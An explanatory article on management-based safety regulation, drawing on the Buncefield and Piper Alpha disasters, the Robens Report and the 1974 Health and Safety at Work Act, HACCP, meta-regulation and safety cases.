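# Enforced self-regulation and mandated safety management systems

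## What these laws require and the problem they address

Governments usually regulate dangerous work by naming the precautions a firm must take or the results it must reach. Under a third approach, the law instead requires the firm to study its own hazards, write its own rules for controlling them, follow those rules and let someone check that it does. Scholars call this management-based regulation, and the procedures it requires make up a safety management system (SMS). In 1982 John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, described a strict form called enforced self-regulation, in which the state approves the firm's rules and can punish the firm for breaking them. Legislators have since applied versions of the approach to food factories, chemical plants, airlines and railways, and in 2025 and 2026 to the developers of the most capable AI models.

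The approach is meant to address inspectors knowing less about a plant than the people who run it. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) build their analysis in *Management-Based Regulation* on this gap. They assume that a firm can generally work out how to reduce a danger more cheaply than a government can, but has too little reason to pay for the search or reveal what it finds. A food company, for example, has its own reasons to avoid poisoning its customers, but they lead it to do less than the public would want.

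Inspectors are also few, and adding more would not always help. American law requires government inspectors to be present continuously in meat plants, but, as Coglianese and Lazer recount, looking at and smelling carcasses is a poor way to detect microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture therefore began to require meat and poultry firms to identify the points in their own production where they could control contamination, and to set limits at those points.

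Detailed rules also go out of date. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) gives the example of research laboratories, whose chemical wastes change whenever their experiments do. A regulator writing fixed rules for all of them would need a huge amount of information and would have to keep replacing it.

### Three rules for one tank

On 11 December 2005, a tank at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London, overflowed because nobody stopped the pipeline filling it with petrol in time. More than 250,000 litres escaped from the tank, Tank 912. The petrol formed a cloud of vapour, which a spark ignited. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed no one, and the fire burned for five days. The account of the causes used here comes from *Buncefield*, a report by the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Competent Authority, the two British agencies that jointly enforce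 the COMAH Regulations.

A legislator could write any of these rules for such a tank:

| Kind of rule | Possible wording | What an inspector checks |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | The operator shall fit every tank with a high-level switch, separate from the level gauge, that stops the inflow without human action. | Whether the switch is there, is of the right type and works on test |
| Performance-based | The operator shall keep the chance of an overflow below one in 10,000 per tank per year. | Spill records, and the calculation behind the operator's figure |
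| Management-based | The operator shall identify the ways a tank can overfill, choose and document controls, test them, record and correct failures, and arrange an audit every three years. | The hazard study, procedures, test results, fault log and audit reports, and whether staff work as these documents describe |

Prescriptive rules are the easiest to inspect. After the Buncefield explosion, the official investigation board wanted a mandatory rule of this kind, according to Process Engineering's *Lessons from Buncefield*. But the board also wanted sites to move from simple switches to more advanced fail-safe sensors, so a rule that named the switch would already have needed revision. Tank 912 had an independent switch whose test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The supplier had not made this clear, and the installers left the padlock off, apparently because they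 thought it was a guard against tampering. The lever could then fall and disable the switch. An inspector with a checklist would have found the switch in place. To add the padlock to the checklist, the regulator would have had to know what it was for, which the site operator and its contractor had both missed.

The performance-based rule fails for a different reason when accidents are rare. Suppose that one tank has a 1 in 100 chance of overflowing each year and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The first will get through ten years without a spill about 90% of the time (0.99 to the tenth power is 0.904), and the second 99.9% of the time. Ten years without a spill therefore hardly help an inspector tell the tanks apart, although the first is 100 times as likely to overflow in a given year. The inspector has to rely on the operator's own calculation, which may assume that the switch works.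 Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest case for management-based regulation where governments cannot readily measure results and firms differ too much for one prescribed technology to suit them all.

Britain also had a goal-setting duty, a broad obligation that leaves the firm to work out how to meet it. The COMAH Regulations required operators to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents. That wording covers a missing padlock, but it gives an inspector little to look for before an accident. After the Buncefield explosion, a court fined the site's operator £1 million for breaching this duty.

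Under the management-based rule, an inspector can ask how the operator knows that the switch still works after each test. How much else an inspector can check depends on how the rule is written. A 1989 Massachusetts law requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less and to have an authorised planner certify the plan, but it does not require them to carry the plan out. The federal rules on chemical accidents go further, and inspectors may arrive unannounced to check whether a firm has followed its own plan.

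### The working cycle

A safety management system is a repeating cycle. Engineers and operators who know the tank first identify the hazards by working through the ways it could overfill. They then assess how likely and how harmful each one is. The American process safety rule of 1992, as Coglianese and Lazer describe it, has firms consider how many workers an accident could affect and what incidents the equipment has had. Managers choose the controls, which may be devices, written procedures or training, and operators follow them. Maintenance staff test the controls, supervisors log the faults, and auditors from outside the plant's chain of command review the whole system. The plant manager corrects any problems, or senior executives and the board do so when the work needs money or people that the plant does not have. The team should repeat the process whenever equipment or staffing changes.

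The safety management loop at Buncefield had gaps at every stage. Nobody had carried out a risk assessment of control room operations. The written procedures for filling tanks did not explain when, if ever, staff could fill past the high-level alarm, and each of the eight supervisors used the alarms differently. Between 31 August and 11 December 2005, the gauge on Tank 912 stuck 14 times. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it and letting it settle. On other occasions the contractor came out, but never properly established the cause. Nobody recorded any of this in the electronic defect log, and the Operations Manager did not know how often the gauge was failing.

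That last detail complicates the premise that the firm knows its own hazards. The supervisors knew that the gauge was unreliable, and one of them had asked for a back-up switch, but the people who controlled budgets and staffing did not have the same understanding of the problem. A regulator who relies on the firm's knowledge therefore also relies on staff to pass it up to the people who control the resources.

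### Safety culture and safety climate

Whether a tired supervisor on a night shift logs a stuck gauge depends on safety culture as well as procedure. Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that determine how people in an organisation treat danger when no one is checking. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* begin with technical assessment and containment and end with three recommendations on culture and leadership.

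The term "safety culture" comes from nuclear power. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident but left its meaning open. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that nuclear safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance" and take priority over everything else. By 2016 the agency had widened the definition to cover protection and safety in general, as ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) records. There are many rival definitions. *What is safety culture?*, from the British rail safety body RSSB, finds no universal one and lists "the way we do things around here" as one of several in use.

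The 1991 document divides safety culture into a framework, which managers build, and the response of staff who work within it. A management system belongs to the framework. The advisory group argued that it is not enough for staff to follow good practices mechanically, because the work also needs alertness, judgement and a questioning attitude. The group expected every organisation to reply that it already did all this, so it added a list of tangible signs and questions for testing that claim. Even if such attitudes are useful, it does not follow that a law can demand them.

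Safety climate is a narrower concept. It is the workforce's shared perception, at a given time, of how much priority safety really has, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. A survey can reveal distrust or fear that a procedure manual would not. But workers can honestly report that their managers care about safety while unaware of a hazard that nobody has explained to them. None of the staff at Buncefield knew that the padlock on top of the tank mattered, so a survey of them could not have revealed the problem. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which examined the safety culture of five American refineries, surveyed the workforce but also visited the sites, interviewed staff and managers, read documents and sent in technical consultants.

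### Personal injuries and major accidents

BP had set up that panel, led by former US Secretary of State James Baker, after an accident at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170 on 23 March 2005. BP's personal injury rates had improved significantly in the years before the accident, and the company took this as a sign that its refineries were also controlling the risk of fires and explosions. The panel concluded that this had given BP a false sense of confidence.

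The two kinds of harm have different causes and need different precautions. Slips, falls, cuts and vehicle accidents mostly hurt one worker at a time, and a firm reduces them with handrails, gloves and driving rules. A major accident begins with a leak, corrosion, excess pressure or an overfilled tank, and it can kill people across the site and beyond the fence. Preventing it takes equipment inspections, working alarms, sound engineering and control over changes. Personal injuries are also common enough for managers to see the rate move from year to year, whereas a refinery may run for decades on failing equipment before a major accident happens. Managers who judge a site by its injury rate will reward the work that lowers that rate, and the panel noted that BP was not the only company to judge sites this way.

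The same slant appeared at Buncefield, where the COMAH Competent Authority found that the safety management system concentrated too closely on personal safety. Total, the oil company that ran the depot day to day, evaluated its contractors' performance on site, but the evaluation covered personal protection. It did not test whether the firm that fitted the high-level switch understood it.

### Telling a working system from a paper one

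All these laws raise the question of whether a legal duty to run a safety management system changes what people do or only what they write down. In paper compliance, an organization produces the required documents, but the work they describe is not done or has no effect on risk.

British law required the Buncefield site to have a safety report, which included its safety management system. According to the safety report, the site had critically reviewed its list of safety-critical parts on the basis of a risk assessment, but staff had in fact compiled the list without any real rationale. The report also required a formal review before anyone replaced critical equipment, yet nobody considered one when the contractor replaced the switch on Tank 912 in 2004. A contractor had written the report. The operating company had no employees, and its board, which met twice a year, never scrutinised the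 report. The COMAH Competent Authority also judged that the accident might well not have happened if staff had put into practice the loss control manual that head office had sent them. On that view, at least some of the documents were good, but staff failed to put them into practice. The Authority made this judgement with hindsight, after more than four years of investigation at a depot that had exploded. Other depots that had the same gaps but did not explode received no such examination.

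Some signs are visible without an explosion, and one way to find them is to compare records that people keep for different purposes. The contractor's call-outs for the gauge on Tank 912 would have shown a pattern that was missing from the defect log. An empty defect log is a bad sign when a contractor is often called out for repairs. More generally, Edgar Schein, a scholar of organisational culture quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, advises looking for conflicts between what an organisation professes and what its members visibly do, then finding out what drives the behaviour.

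An inspector can also question the person who tests the switch. If the system works, that person can explain what the switch protects against and what state to leave it in after the test. The IAEA's list of questions includes whether staff follow procedures even when a quicker method is available, and whether they stop and think when something unforeseen happens. The IAEA treats reports of errors that had no apparent consequences as a good sign. A rise in reports may therefore mean that the equipment is getting worse or that people have become more willing to speak up, and an inspector can tell which only from the equipment's test results.

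A company's response to a known fault is harder to fake than its paperwork. The BP panel found that audits at the refineries kept turning up the same uncorrected problems, and that equipment inspections and tests were overdue. A compliance audit, which only establishes that a procedure exists, can miss such failures, whereas an effectiveness audit checks whether the procedure reduces the risk.

The most telling evidence comes when safety conflicts with output or saving money. By the first week of April 2004, people at Buncefield knew that the earlier switch on Tank 912 did not work, but they kept using the tank and had no new switch until 1 July. Tank 911, which was very busy, ran for at least nine months without any such switch. Supervisors worked 12-hour shifts, sometimes 84 hours in seven days, and handed over to the next shift in about fifteen minutes that they knew were unpaid. An inspector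 could have learned this from the rosters and tank records without reading the safety report.

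## The Robens Report and self-regulation under general duties

Buncefield's operator breached a broad duty to take all measures necessary. Parliament applied broad duties of this kind to nearly all British workplaces in 1974, on the advice of the Committee on Safety and Health at Work. The Committee's chairman, Lord Robens, was a former trade union official and Labour minister who had run the nationalised coal industry through the 1960s. In its 1972 report, known as the Robens Report, the Committee argued that Britain had too much safety law of the wrong kind and that industry should do more to regulate itself.

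### British law before 1974

Parliament had dealt with dangers one at a time, often after a disaster. It first required factory owners to fence dangerous machinery in 1844. In *Accidents and Apathy*, the historian Christopher Sirrs counts nine acts and over 500 sets of regulations in force before 1974. Esbester notes that some even fixed the size of the guards on particular machines. A chemical plant could face several conflicting requirements. No requirements applied to hospitals and schools, and about 8 million people, almost a third of the workforce, had no statutory protection from accidents and illness at work.

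In England, five government departments and seven inspectorates shared enforcement. The system was also slow. Ashton (2022), in *Why Robens?*, recounts the Committee's finding that a new factory regulation took five years on average to get from first draft to law, and that one had taken fifteen.

About 1,000 people a year died at work and half a million were injured. Factories reported 268,648 accidents in 1964, almost a third more than the year before, which alarmed ministers. It was hard to tell how much more dangerous factories had become, because government surveys at the time found that employers failed to report about 40% of the accidents they should have. Deaths, which are harder to hide, fell by around a third between 1961 and 1970 (Spence, 2022, *What difference did Robens make?*), so the case for reform did not rest on a rising death toll.

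The government had been trying to revise the main acts since 1967, but unions, employers and other bodies could not agree on how. Barbara Castle, the employment secretary, also thought the proposals too limited. In May 1970 she appointed a small committee, largely to break the deadlock. Vic Feather, who led the Trades Union Congress (TUC), suggested Robens as chairman. The choice was awkward because Robens had headed the National Coal Board in 1966, when one of its spoil tips slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people. A tribunal strongly criticised him and the Board, which had taken a long time to admit liability. Ashton quotes Iain McLean, a professor who studied the Aberfan papers, as calling the appointment "beyond satire".

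### The Committee's argument

The Committee's reasoning comes down to four claims:

1. Apathy is the most important single reason for accidents at work.
2. A mass of detailed law breeds apathy, because it teaches employers and workers to think of safety as the government's job.
3. Employers and workers share an interest in preventing accidents, so they can cooperate on safety more easily than on most other matters.
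4. The law should therefore set general goals and leave the people who create the risks, and those who work with them, to meet those goals through "a more effectively self-regulating system".

The Committee meant something fairly formal by self-regulation. It praised a firm whose directors had issued a safety policy and whose departments held monthly safety meetings. The firm also ran safety audits and did not use new equipment without a clearance certificate. The firm's accident rate was about a fifth of the average for its industry. Ashton observes that the Committee generally found such practice in large organisations with significant hazards, such as Esso's refinery at Fawley. These firms had staff and money that a small workshop lacked, so their success was weak evidence that industry in general would regulate itself well.

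### Objections to the argument

Ashton reports that the Committee supported its claim about apathy with one statistic, that nobody had broken a specific regulation in five out of six reported factory accidents. This suggests that detailed rules missed the causes of most accidents, but it does not show that anyone was apathetic. An employer who cares about safety can still run a plant with dangers that no regulation mentions. In *Safety or Profit* (1973), Theo Nichols and Peter Armstrong attacked the apathy argument as superficial and warned that laws built on it would leave millions of workers exposed to unacceptable risks. At Buncefield, for example, the supervisors' 84-hour weeks and unpaid handovers explain more than their attitudes do.

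Some critics also read the word "apathy" as blaming injured workers. This reading is only partly fair, because the Committee held managers at least as responsible as workers and told employers to look to their own attitudes first. But the critics had some reason for suspicion, since Robens had written in a 1970 book that an incapacitated man was very often responsible for his own tragedy.

The claim that too much law caused the apathy is weaker still, because weak enforcement could have had the same effect. In 1970 factory inspectors made 300,000 visits and prosecuted fewer than 3,000 offences, and the average fine was £40. W. H. Thompson, a solicitor whom some 10,000 injured workers consulted each year, told the Committee that the Factories Act was not enforced in practice. An employer who expects at most a £40 fine has little reason to think about safety, however few laws there are. The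 lawyer Anthony Woolf called the Report "The Wrong Approach" in the title of a 1973 article.

The history of safety committees, in which managers and workers discuss hazards, also counts against the Robens Committee. In 1956 an official advisory council called for more safety committees but left firms to set them up voluntarily. By 1964 the largest firms had fewer than before. In 1966 the Minister of Labour threatened to make them compulsory, and their number rose from 5,826 that year to 9,847 in 1969. Robens and his colleagues cited the resulting coverage as a sign of healthy voluntary cooperation. Sirrs concludes instead that voluntary effort had failed until ministers threatened to legislate.

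Patrick Kinnersly, whose handbook *The Hazards of Work* appeared in 1973, called the idea of a shared interest "a dangerous myth". Employers and workers both want to avoid accidents, but they can disagree about how much to spend on preventing them, because the employer pays for precautions such as a second switch or a slower production line, and the worker suffers the injury if they are not taken. The Committee saw no legitimate scope for bargaining over safety, which left workers with little recourse if consultation failed. The legal scholar Robert Baldwin later argued that this faith in cooperation had given the Committee an almost "starry-eyed" view of rules and enforcement.

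Steve Tombs and David Whyte (2010) were more concerned with how governments used the model. They argue that the Robens philosophy served as a blueprint for deregulation in the 1980s and 1990s. The model relies on the state, employers and unions each doing their part, and it collapses if budget cuts stop the regulator from enforcing the law properly. Unions also weakened. The University of Portsmouth's *The UK's Health and Safety at Work Act is 50* records that their membership declined after peaking in 1979.

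Ashton, a former inspector, replies that the Committee expressly denied wanting a slacker approach. It asked for much higher fines and for licences in especially hazardous trades, and it wanted inspectors to concentrate on serious problems. This is a good answer to the charge that Robens intended deregulation, but a weaker one to Tombs and Whyte, because a later government could keep the general duties and still cut the number of inspectors.

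### Why the argument convinced people

Sirrs attributes the Report's success to the circumstances of its time, without claiming that its reasoning was sound. Factory inspectors had preferred persuasion to prosecution since the nineteenth century. By the late 1960s they believed they had dealt with most of the hazards that guards and ventilation could control, and that more rules would achieve little. Ministers were worried about low productivity, and officials estimated that ten times as many working days were lost to occupational accidents and disease as to strikes. Unions and employers preferred to settle their affairs without state involvement. Self-regulation suited all these groups and seemed practical.

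The archives also show how little the Committee tested what officials told it. Civil servants on loan from government departments ran its secretariat. Six months into the inquiry, they passed on the Factory Inspectorate's belief that a mass of detailed law might inhibit self-help, and the final report contains almost the same argument. The TUC asked for more inspectors, higher fines and specific rules, arguing that general requirements are harder to enforce. Sirrs finds that the Committee quickly dismissed the TUC's view on resources and enforcement. By January 1971, 18 months before publication, members had already agreed that legislation could achieve only so much.

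Even so, the TUC joined the Confederation of British Industry (CBI), the main employers' body, in urging the government to legislate. A Conservative minister introduced a bill in January 1974 and a Labour government passed it that July with only minor changes.

### The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974

Section 2 of the Act requires every employer to ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", its employees' health, safety and welfare at work. It names the main elements, including safe equipment and ways of working, training and supervision, but leaves the employer to decide what each requires. Other sections protect the public and put duties on the self-employed, manufacturers and workers. *Unravelling the maze* (Myers, 2022) describes these duties as a criminal law version of the common law duty of care, which judges had developed in compensation claims. An employer can therefore commit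 an offence before anyone gets hurt.

According to Ashton, reformers accepted the words "reasonably practicable" to get such wide duties. The Court of Appeal had already interpreted the phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner's death in an underground roadway. The court weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An employer may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

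Suppose that a guard costs £3,000 a year and would prevent injuries that the employer values at £2,000 a year. On an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, the employer would not fit it. Under the *Edwards* test it probably should, because a cost 50% higher than the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. If the guard cost £200,000 a year, the employer could refuse. The court set no ratio, so firms and inspectors can reasonably disagree about a wide range of cases between these two. Under the Act, an employer who is prosecuted must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

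Such a duty adapts to new machinery without a new regulation, but a manager who reads it does not learn what to do on Monday morning. The Act's answer was a set of supporting devices:

- **Written policies.** An employer with five or more staff must write down its safety policy and its arrangements for carrying it out, and show them to the workforce. This is the part of the Act closest to management-based regulation. No official has to approve the policy, however, as one would under the model that Braithwaite proposed eight years later.
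- **Approved codes of practice.** The regulator can approve a code that gives practical advice on meeting a duty. Breaking the code is not itself an offence, but in a prosecution the employer must then show that it met the duty in some other way.
- **Safety representatives.** The Committee had wanted only a general duty to consult workers. Under regulations of 1977, recognised unions gained the right to appoint their own representatives, and regulations of 1996 extended consultation to workplaces without a union.
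- **Notices.** An inspector can issue an improvement notice, which gives the employer a deadline for putting a breach right, or a prohibition notice, which stops an activity that risks serious injury. Ignoring either is a crime.

Myers considers the notices a great success. Inspectors had previously needed a court order, and they obtained only a handful a year. Under the Act they came to issue thousands of notices, and employers appealed against few. This success fits poorly with the idea that safety comes mainly from voluntary effort, since a notice is a direct order from the state.

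The Committee wanted the codes to replace regulations wherever possible, but the regulator mostly issued them to explain regulations. From the mid-1980s European law brought more regulations, some of which specified how employers should manage risk. The 1988 regulations on hazardous substances, for example, expressly required employers to assess the risks of exposure. British law thus moved some way from setting goals towards requiring particular management procedures.

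### Accident data and template policies

The Committee had also recommended that companies publish figures on accidents and occupational disease in their annual reports, along with the steps they had taken to prevent them. Section 79 of the Act let ministers require this, but they never did, and Parliament repealed the section in 1985. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act, encouraged companies to report voluntarily instead. Workers, investors and neighbours therefore lost a way to check whether self-regulation was working at a particular firm, although mandatory reporting would have cost the state little.

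Businesses soon asked the regulator for a template for their written policies. Officials refused at first because they thought the value lay in working out the policy, and they feared that firms would copy a model text to satisfy the law and change nothing. They gave way after a government review of regulation in the early 1990s and published guidance aimed mainly at small and medium-sized firms. A workshop with six employees may not know how to begin writing a policy, but one copied from an official form is little evidence of how the workshop is run. Ashton reports that people have argued about the practical value of written policies in such small businesses ever since.

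### Deaths since 1974

According to the official figures Spence analysed, the rate of fatal injury at work fell by 88% between 1974 and 2019/20, or 4.8% a year. It has been broadly flat since about 2010. He ended his series in 2019/20 because HSE statisticians had warned against reading trends across the pandemic years. Spence was HSE's chief statistician, and Ashton, Eves and colleagues, who wrote *Reflections on Robens* and commissioned his analysis, are retired senior HSE officials. They had an interest in a favourable verdict, though Spence is careful about what the figures can support.

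Deaths were already falling by about 3.5% a year during the 1960s, before the Act, so the 88% fall may not all be due to the Act. If the death rate had kept falling at that speed for 45 years, it would have ended up 80% lower (0.965 to the 45th power is 0.20). The actual rate in 2019/20 was about two-fifths below that level. This comparison is rough because the older figures come from a different set of records and nobody knows whether the earlier trend would have lasted.

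The decline of heavy industry explains part of the fall. In the late 1960s about 150 workers a year died in mines and quarries, roughly as many as died in all British workplaces in the late 2010s. Manufacturing's share of employment fell from 26.9% to 7.6% after 1974. The best estimate of the effect comes from a 2005 study of non-fatal injuries by the Warwick Institute for Employment Research for HSE. The injury rate fell by about a third between 1986 and 2003, and the shift towards safer occupations alone would have cut it by about 20%, which is roughly 60% of the improvement. Spence gives no equivalent figure for deaths, where the share could be larger or smaller.

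Comparing Britain with other countries is another way to look for the Act's effect. Over similar periods the fatal injury rate fell by 4.4% a year in France, 4.5% in Spain and 4.7% in Poland, almost as fast as in Britain. Britain's non-fatal injury rate fell by 4.0% a year from 1986/87, faster than in France (2.4%) and Spain (2.0%) but slower than in Germany (4.4%). In 2018 the United Kingdom had 0.61 deaths per 100,000 employees, against a European Union average of 1.17, after an adjustment for the mix of industries. Spence concludes that the Robens system deserves part of the credit for safer workplaces, especially for fewer non-fatal injuries, but he found too little evidence to judge its effect on work-related illness.

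His comparison depends on the other countries having different systems from Britain's, but some had borrowed from it. Canada, where deaths fell by 4.6% a year, adopted a version of the Robens approach, as did Australia and New Zealand. A 1989 European directive also led member states to adopt common duties on managing risk. A similar rate of improvement abroad may therefore mean that the British model made little difference, or that other countries were using parts of it.

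National death rates are even less useful for studying explosions and other major accidents, which are too rare to shape the trend. Spence left these accidents out and suggested studying them through warning signs such as gas leaks. Lawmakers also came to treat major hazards separately. On 1 June 1974, weeks before the Act passed, an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people. An advisory committee on major hazards then developed a stricter regime in which operators of the most dangerous sites had to submit safety reports for the regulator to assess. Britain extended similar scrutiny to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988.

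## Management-based regulation, meta-regulation and safety cases

Under the 1974 Act no official had to approve a firm's safety policy. Later regimes for dangerous industries often gave officials a larger part in the firm's planning. Scholars have given these regimes several overlapping names, so it helps to distinguish them by who writes the rules, who approves the rules before work begins, and what counts as a violation.

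Braithwaite proposed in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982) that each firm write its own rules, that the state approve them, and that breaking them be an offence. An internal compliance unit would enforce the rules, and its director would have to tell the regulator if managers overruled the unit. As Ford explains in *Macro- and Micro-Level Effects on Responsive Financial Regulation* (2011), a company that failed to set and meet its own standards would face harsher default rules from the state. Braithwaite and the legal scholar Ian Ayres later made the model part of responsive regulation, in which regulators start with persuasion and escalate to penalties only if a firm does not cooperate.

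| Approach | Who writes the rules | Who approves them before work begins | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced self-regulation | The firm | The state | Breaking the firm's approved rules |
| Management-based regulation | The firm, following planning steps that the law lists | Often no one; under some laws, the state or an authorised planner | Failing to plan properly and, under some laws, failing to follow the plan |
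| Meta-regulation | The firm | Varies; in the narrow sense of the term, the regulator | Failing to evaluate, report on and improve the firm's own controls |
| Safety case (British offshore rules) | The operator | The regulator | Operating without an accepted case, or departing from its procedures |

These categories overlap. Coglianese and Lazer use "management-based regulation" as a broad term that includes Braithwaite's model, and Ford calls that model perhaps the original form of management-based regulation.

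### When management-based rules make sense

Coglianese and Lazer give two conditions for management-based rules, that results are hard to measure and that firms differ widely. Both concern what a regulator can easily find out. Fast-changing technology also falls under the second condition, because a precaution that suits firms today may not suit them in a few years. Coglianese and Lazer do not treat the conditions as a strict test, since good management may sometimes achieve more than a prescribed device even in a uniform industry.

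Food processing meets both conditions. Contamination varies within a single batch, so a few samples may miss it, and fresh meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the laboratory has finished. Plants also differ greatly. Even among makers of fruit juice, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) observed, no two used the same source of ingredients or the same technique. Regulators in many countries have therefore adopted Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), the system that American meat and poultry plants have had to use since the late 1990s. A plant that cooks chicken might apply it like this:

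1. Staff draw a flow chart of production and identify the hazards at each stage, including *Salmonella* on the raw meat.
2. They choose the critical control points, where they can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. The oven is one.
3. They set a limit for each point, such as a temperature of at least 74°C in the middle of the meat.
4. They decide how to check the limit and how often, and they record the readings.
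5. If a batch falls short, they keep unsafe food off the market, find the cause and prevent a repeat.
6. They review whether the plan as a whole is working.

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) combined these required steps with performance standards for *Salmonella*. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that the *Salmonella* standards exceeded the department's powers, partly because they counted bacteria already on the meat when it reached the plant.

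### Planning, carrying out the plan and checking

A legislator who chooses this approach must decide whether to require firms to plan, to carry out their plans, or both. Coglianese and Lazer analyse this choice by modelling the firm's decision in two stages. The firm first decides whether to spend an amount Cp on planning, without knowing what it will find. If it doesn't plan, it faces an expected penalty of P1, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If it plans, it learns M, its gain or loss from carrying out the plan, and then decides whether to do so. The expected penalty for planning and then doing nothing is P2, so the firm carries out the plan if M is greater than −P2, meaning that any loss from doing so is smaller than the expected penalty for doing nothing.

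In one of their examples, a study has a 10% chance of finding a change that saves the firm $1 million, and otherwise finds nothing useful. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will pay for the study if it costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that the study finds something that benefits only the public, and the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million on it, the expected result becomes a loss of $100,000 (0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million), even before the cost of the study. A duty to act on whatever a firm finds can therefore discourage it from looking.

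A penalty for not planning can correct this. If the study costs $50,000, the firm expects to lose $150,000 by carrying it out, so P1 must be higher than that. With a one in ten chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $1.5 million. But the firm could still commission a superficial study that was unlikely to find the $2 million problem, so the regulator must be able to tell a good study from a bad one.

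A duty to plan may be enough where a firm's interests are close enough to the public's. The Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals relies on this overlap of interests, and about 80% of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Coglianese and Lazer think firms more often lack sufficient reason either to plan or to act. Food companies are an example, because illnesses are hard to trace to a particular factory.

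Legislators also have to choose how specific to make these duties. Massachusetts regulations require a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals. The federal rules on chemical accidents list eight matters that operating procedures must cover, from the first start-up to equipment inspections. If a duty is vague, inspectors and firms can keep disagreeing about what is adequate, while a very detailed duty removes the flexibility that justified the approach. The FDA tried to avoid both problems by publishing detailed, non-binding guidance, although firms may treat such guidance as binding.

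How well regulators can check firms depends heavily on their resources. Canada approved fish processors' HACCP plans in advance, but the FDA, which had less money for the task, did not. Its inspectors visited about once a year and examined a single product line. On about half of these visits the line was not running, so they could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most fish processors still had noncompliant plans.

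The USDA had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant, but they generally lacked the expertise to judge a hazard analysis. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01, it found significant violations in 44, and in 42 of these the hazard analysis was incomplete. *Salmonella* rates in meat still fell after the rules took effect. The incomplete plans may have helped, but other changes could also explain the fall. Private auditors could ease the shortage of inspectors, but an auditor the firm chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient.

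Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge a difficulty that their two conditions do not remove. If firms differ too much for a regulator to prescribe precautions, the regulator may also struggle to say what good management looks like in each one.

### Meta-regulation

A good plan can become outdated as equipment, staff and hazards change. In *Meta-regulation*, a chapter of *The Open Corporation*, Christine Parker (2002) argued that the law should make companies evaluate their self-regulation and report the results. Regulators could then judge whether that self-regulation was achieving the law's aims, such as safe workplaces. She called this a "triple loop". Under such a law, the operator at Buncefield would have had to report what it had changed after earlier equipment failures.

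*It runs in the family* (Gilad, 2010) places meta-regulation and management-based regulation in one family of "process-oriented regulation". In Gilad's typology, as Ford summarises it, the two differ in how much is known about good controls. Management-based regulation can work if the regulator has a reasonable idea of what a good control system looks like, even if it cannot specify good results. In meta-regulation, neither the regulator nor the firm has more than a provisional idea of good controls, so both must keep revising their ideas in light of experience. Ford thinks this makes meta-regulation more distinctive than Gilad allows. She argues that a regulator that assumes it already knows what good controls are may overlook gaps in its knowledge or fill them without admitting it.

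Meta-regulation also demands more of the state. Gilad thinks it needs a highly capable regulator, a stable agenda and political support, a combination she considers rare. But she expects it to have advantages where regulators are uncertain what to require or where many firms persistently break the rules.

Gunningham (2015) uses "meta-regulation" more narrowly, for schemes in which firms, usually large ones, submit their plans for approval and the regulator "risk-manages" their risk management. Parker (2021), in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*, objects that this reduces her idea to a relationship between one regulator and one company. She also wanted companies to be open to challenge from unions, neighbours and campaigners over their decisions, and she wanted insiders, such as environmental managers and company lawyers, to have enough influence to press the same concerns.

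Some critics think that even the broader version lets businesses avoid the conflict between their own interests and social values, and so escape accountability. Parker replies in *Meta-regulation*, a separate paper on corporate social responsibility, that a law which allowed this would not meet her criteria for meta-regulation. This reply defends the concept, but legislators also need to know how often real laws meet the criteria. Parker wrote in 2021 that the elements her theory requires are often lacking in practice.

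### Piper Alpha and the safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that an operation is acceptably safe. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore platforms after the disaster on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform, killed 167 people, two of them rescuers. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, set out the most likely sequence of events in his 1990 report. On 6 July 1988, day-shift workers took a relief valve off one of two pumps for maintenance and covered the opening with a plate that was not leak-tight. When the other pump stopped that evening, the night shift started the first pump, not knowing that the valve was missing, and the gas that escaped exploded.

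Piper Alpha already had a procedure for preventing such a mistake, a permit-to-work system in which written permits were supposed to show each shift which equipment was out of service. But staff often did not follow it, and managers assumed it was working because no problems were reported. A government inspector had visited the platform that June, and Cullen found the inspection superficial.

On Cullen's recommendation, regulations made in 1992 required the operator of each platform to prepare a safety case. The operator had to identify the hazards that could cause a major accident, evaluate the risks and show that it was reducing them as far as reasonably practicable. It also had to show that its management system was adequate and that it had arranged independent audits of it. The platform could not operate unless HSE had accepted the case, and the operator then had a legal duty to follow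 the procedures in it. This is close to Braithwaite's model because the operator's own document becomes binding.

HSE's acceptance of a safety case means that its assessors consider the operator's approach to managing the hazards adequate on the information before them. Acceptance does not certify that the platform is safe, and the operator remains responsible for safety.

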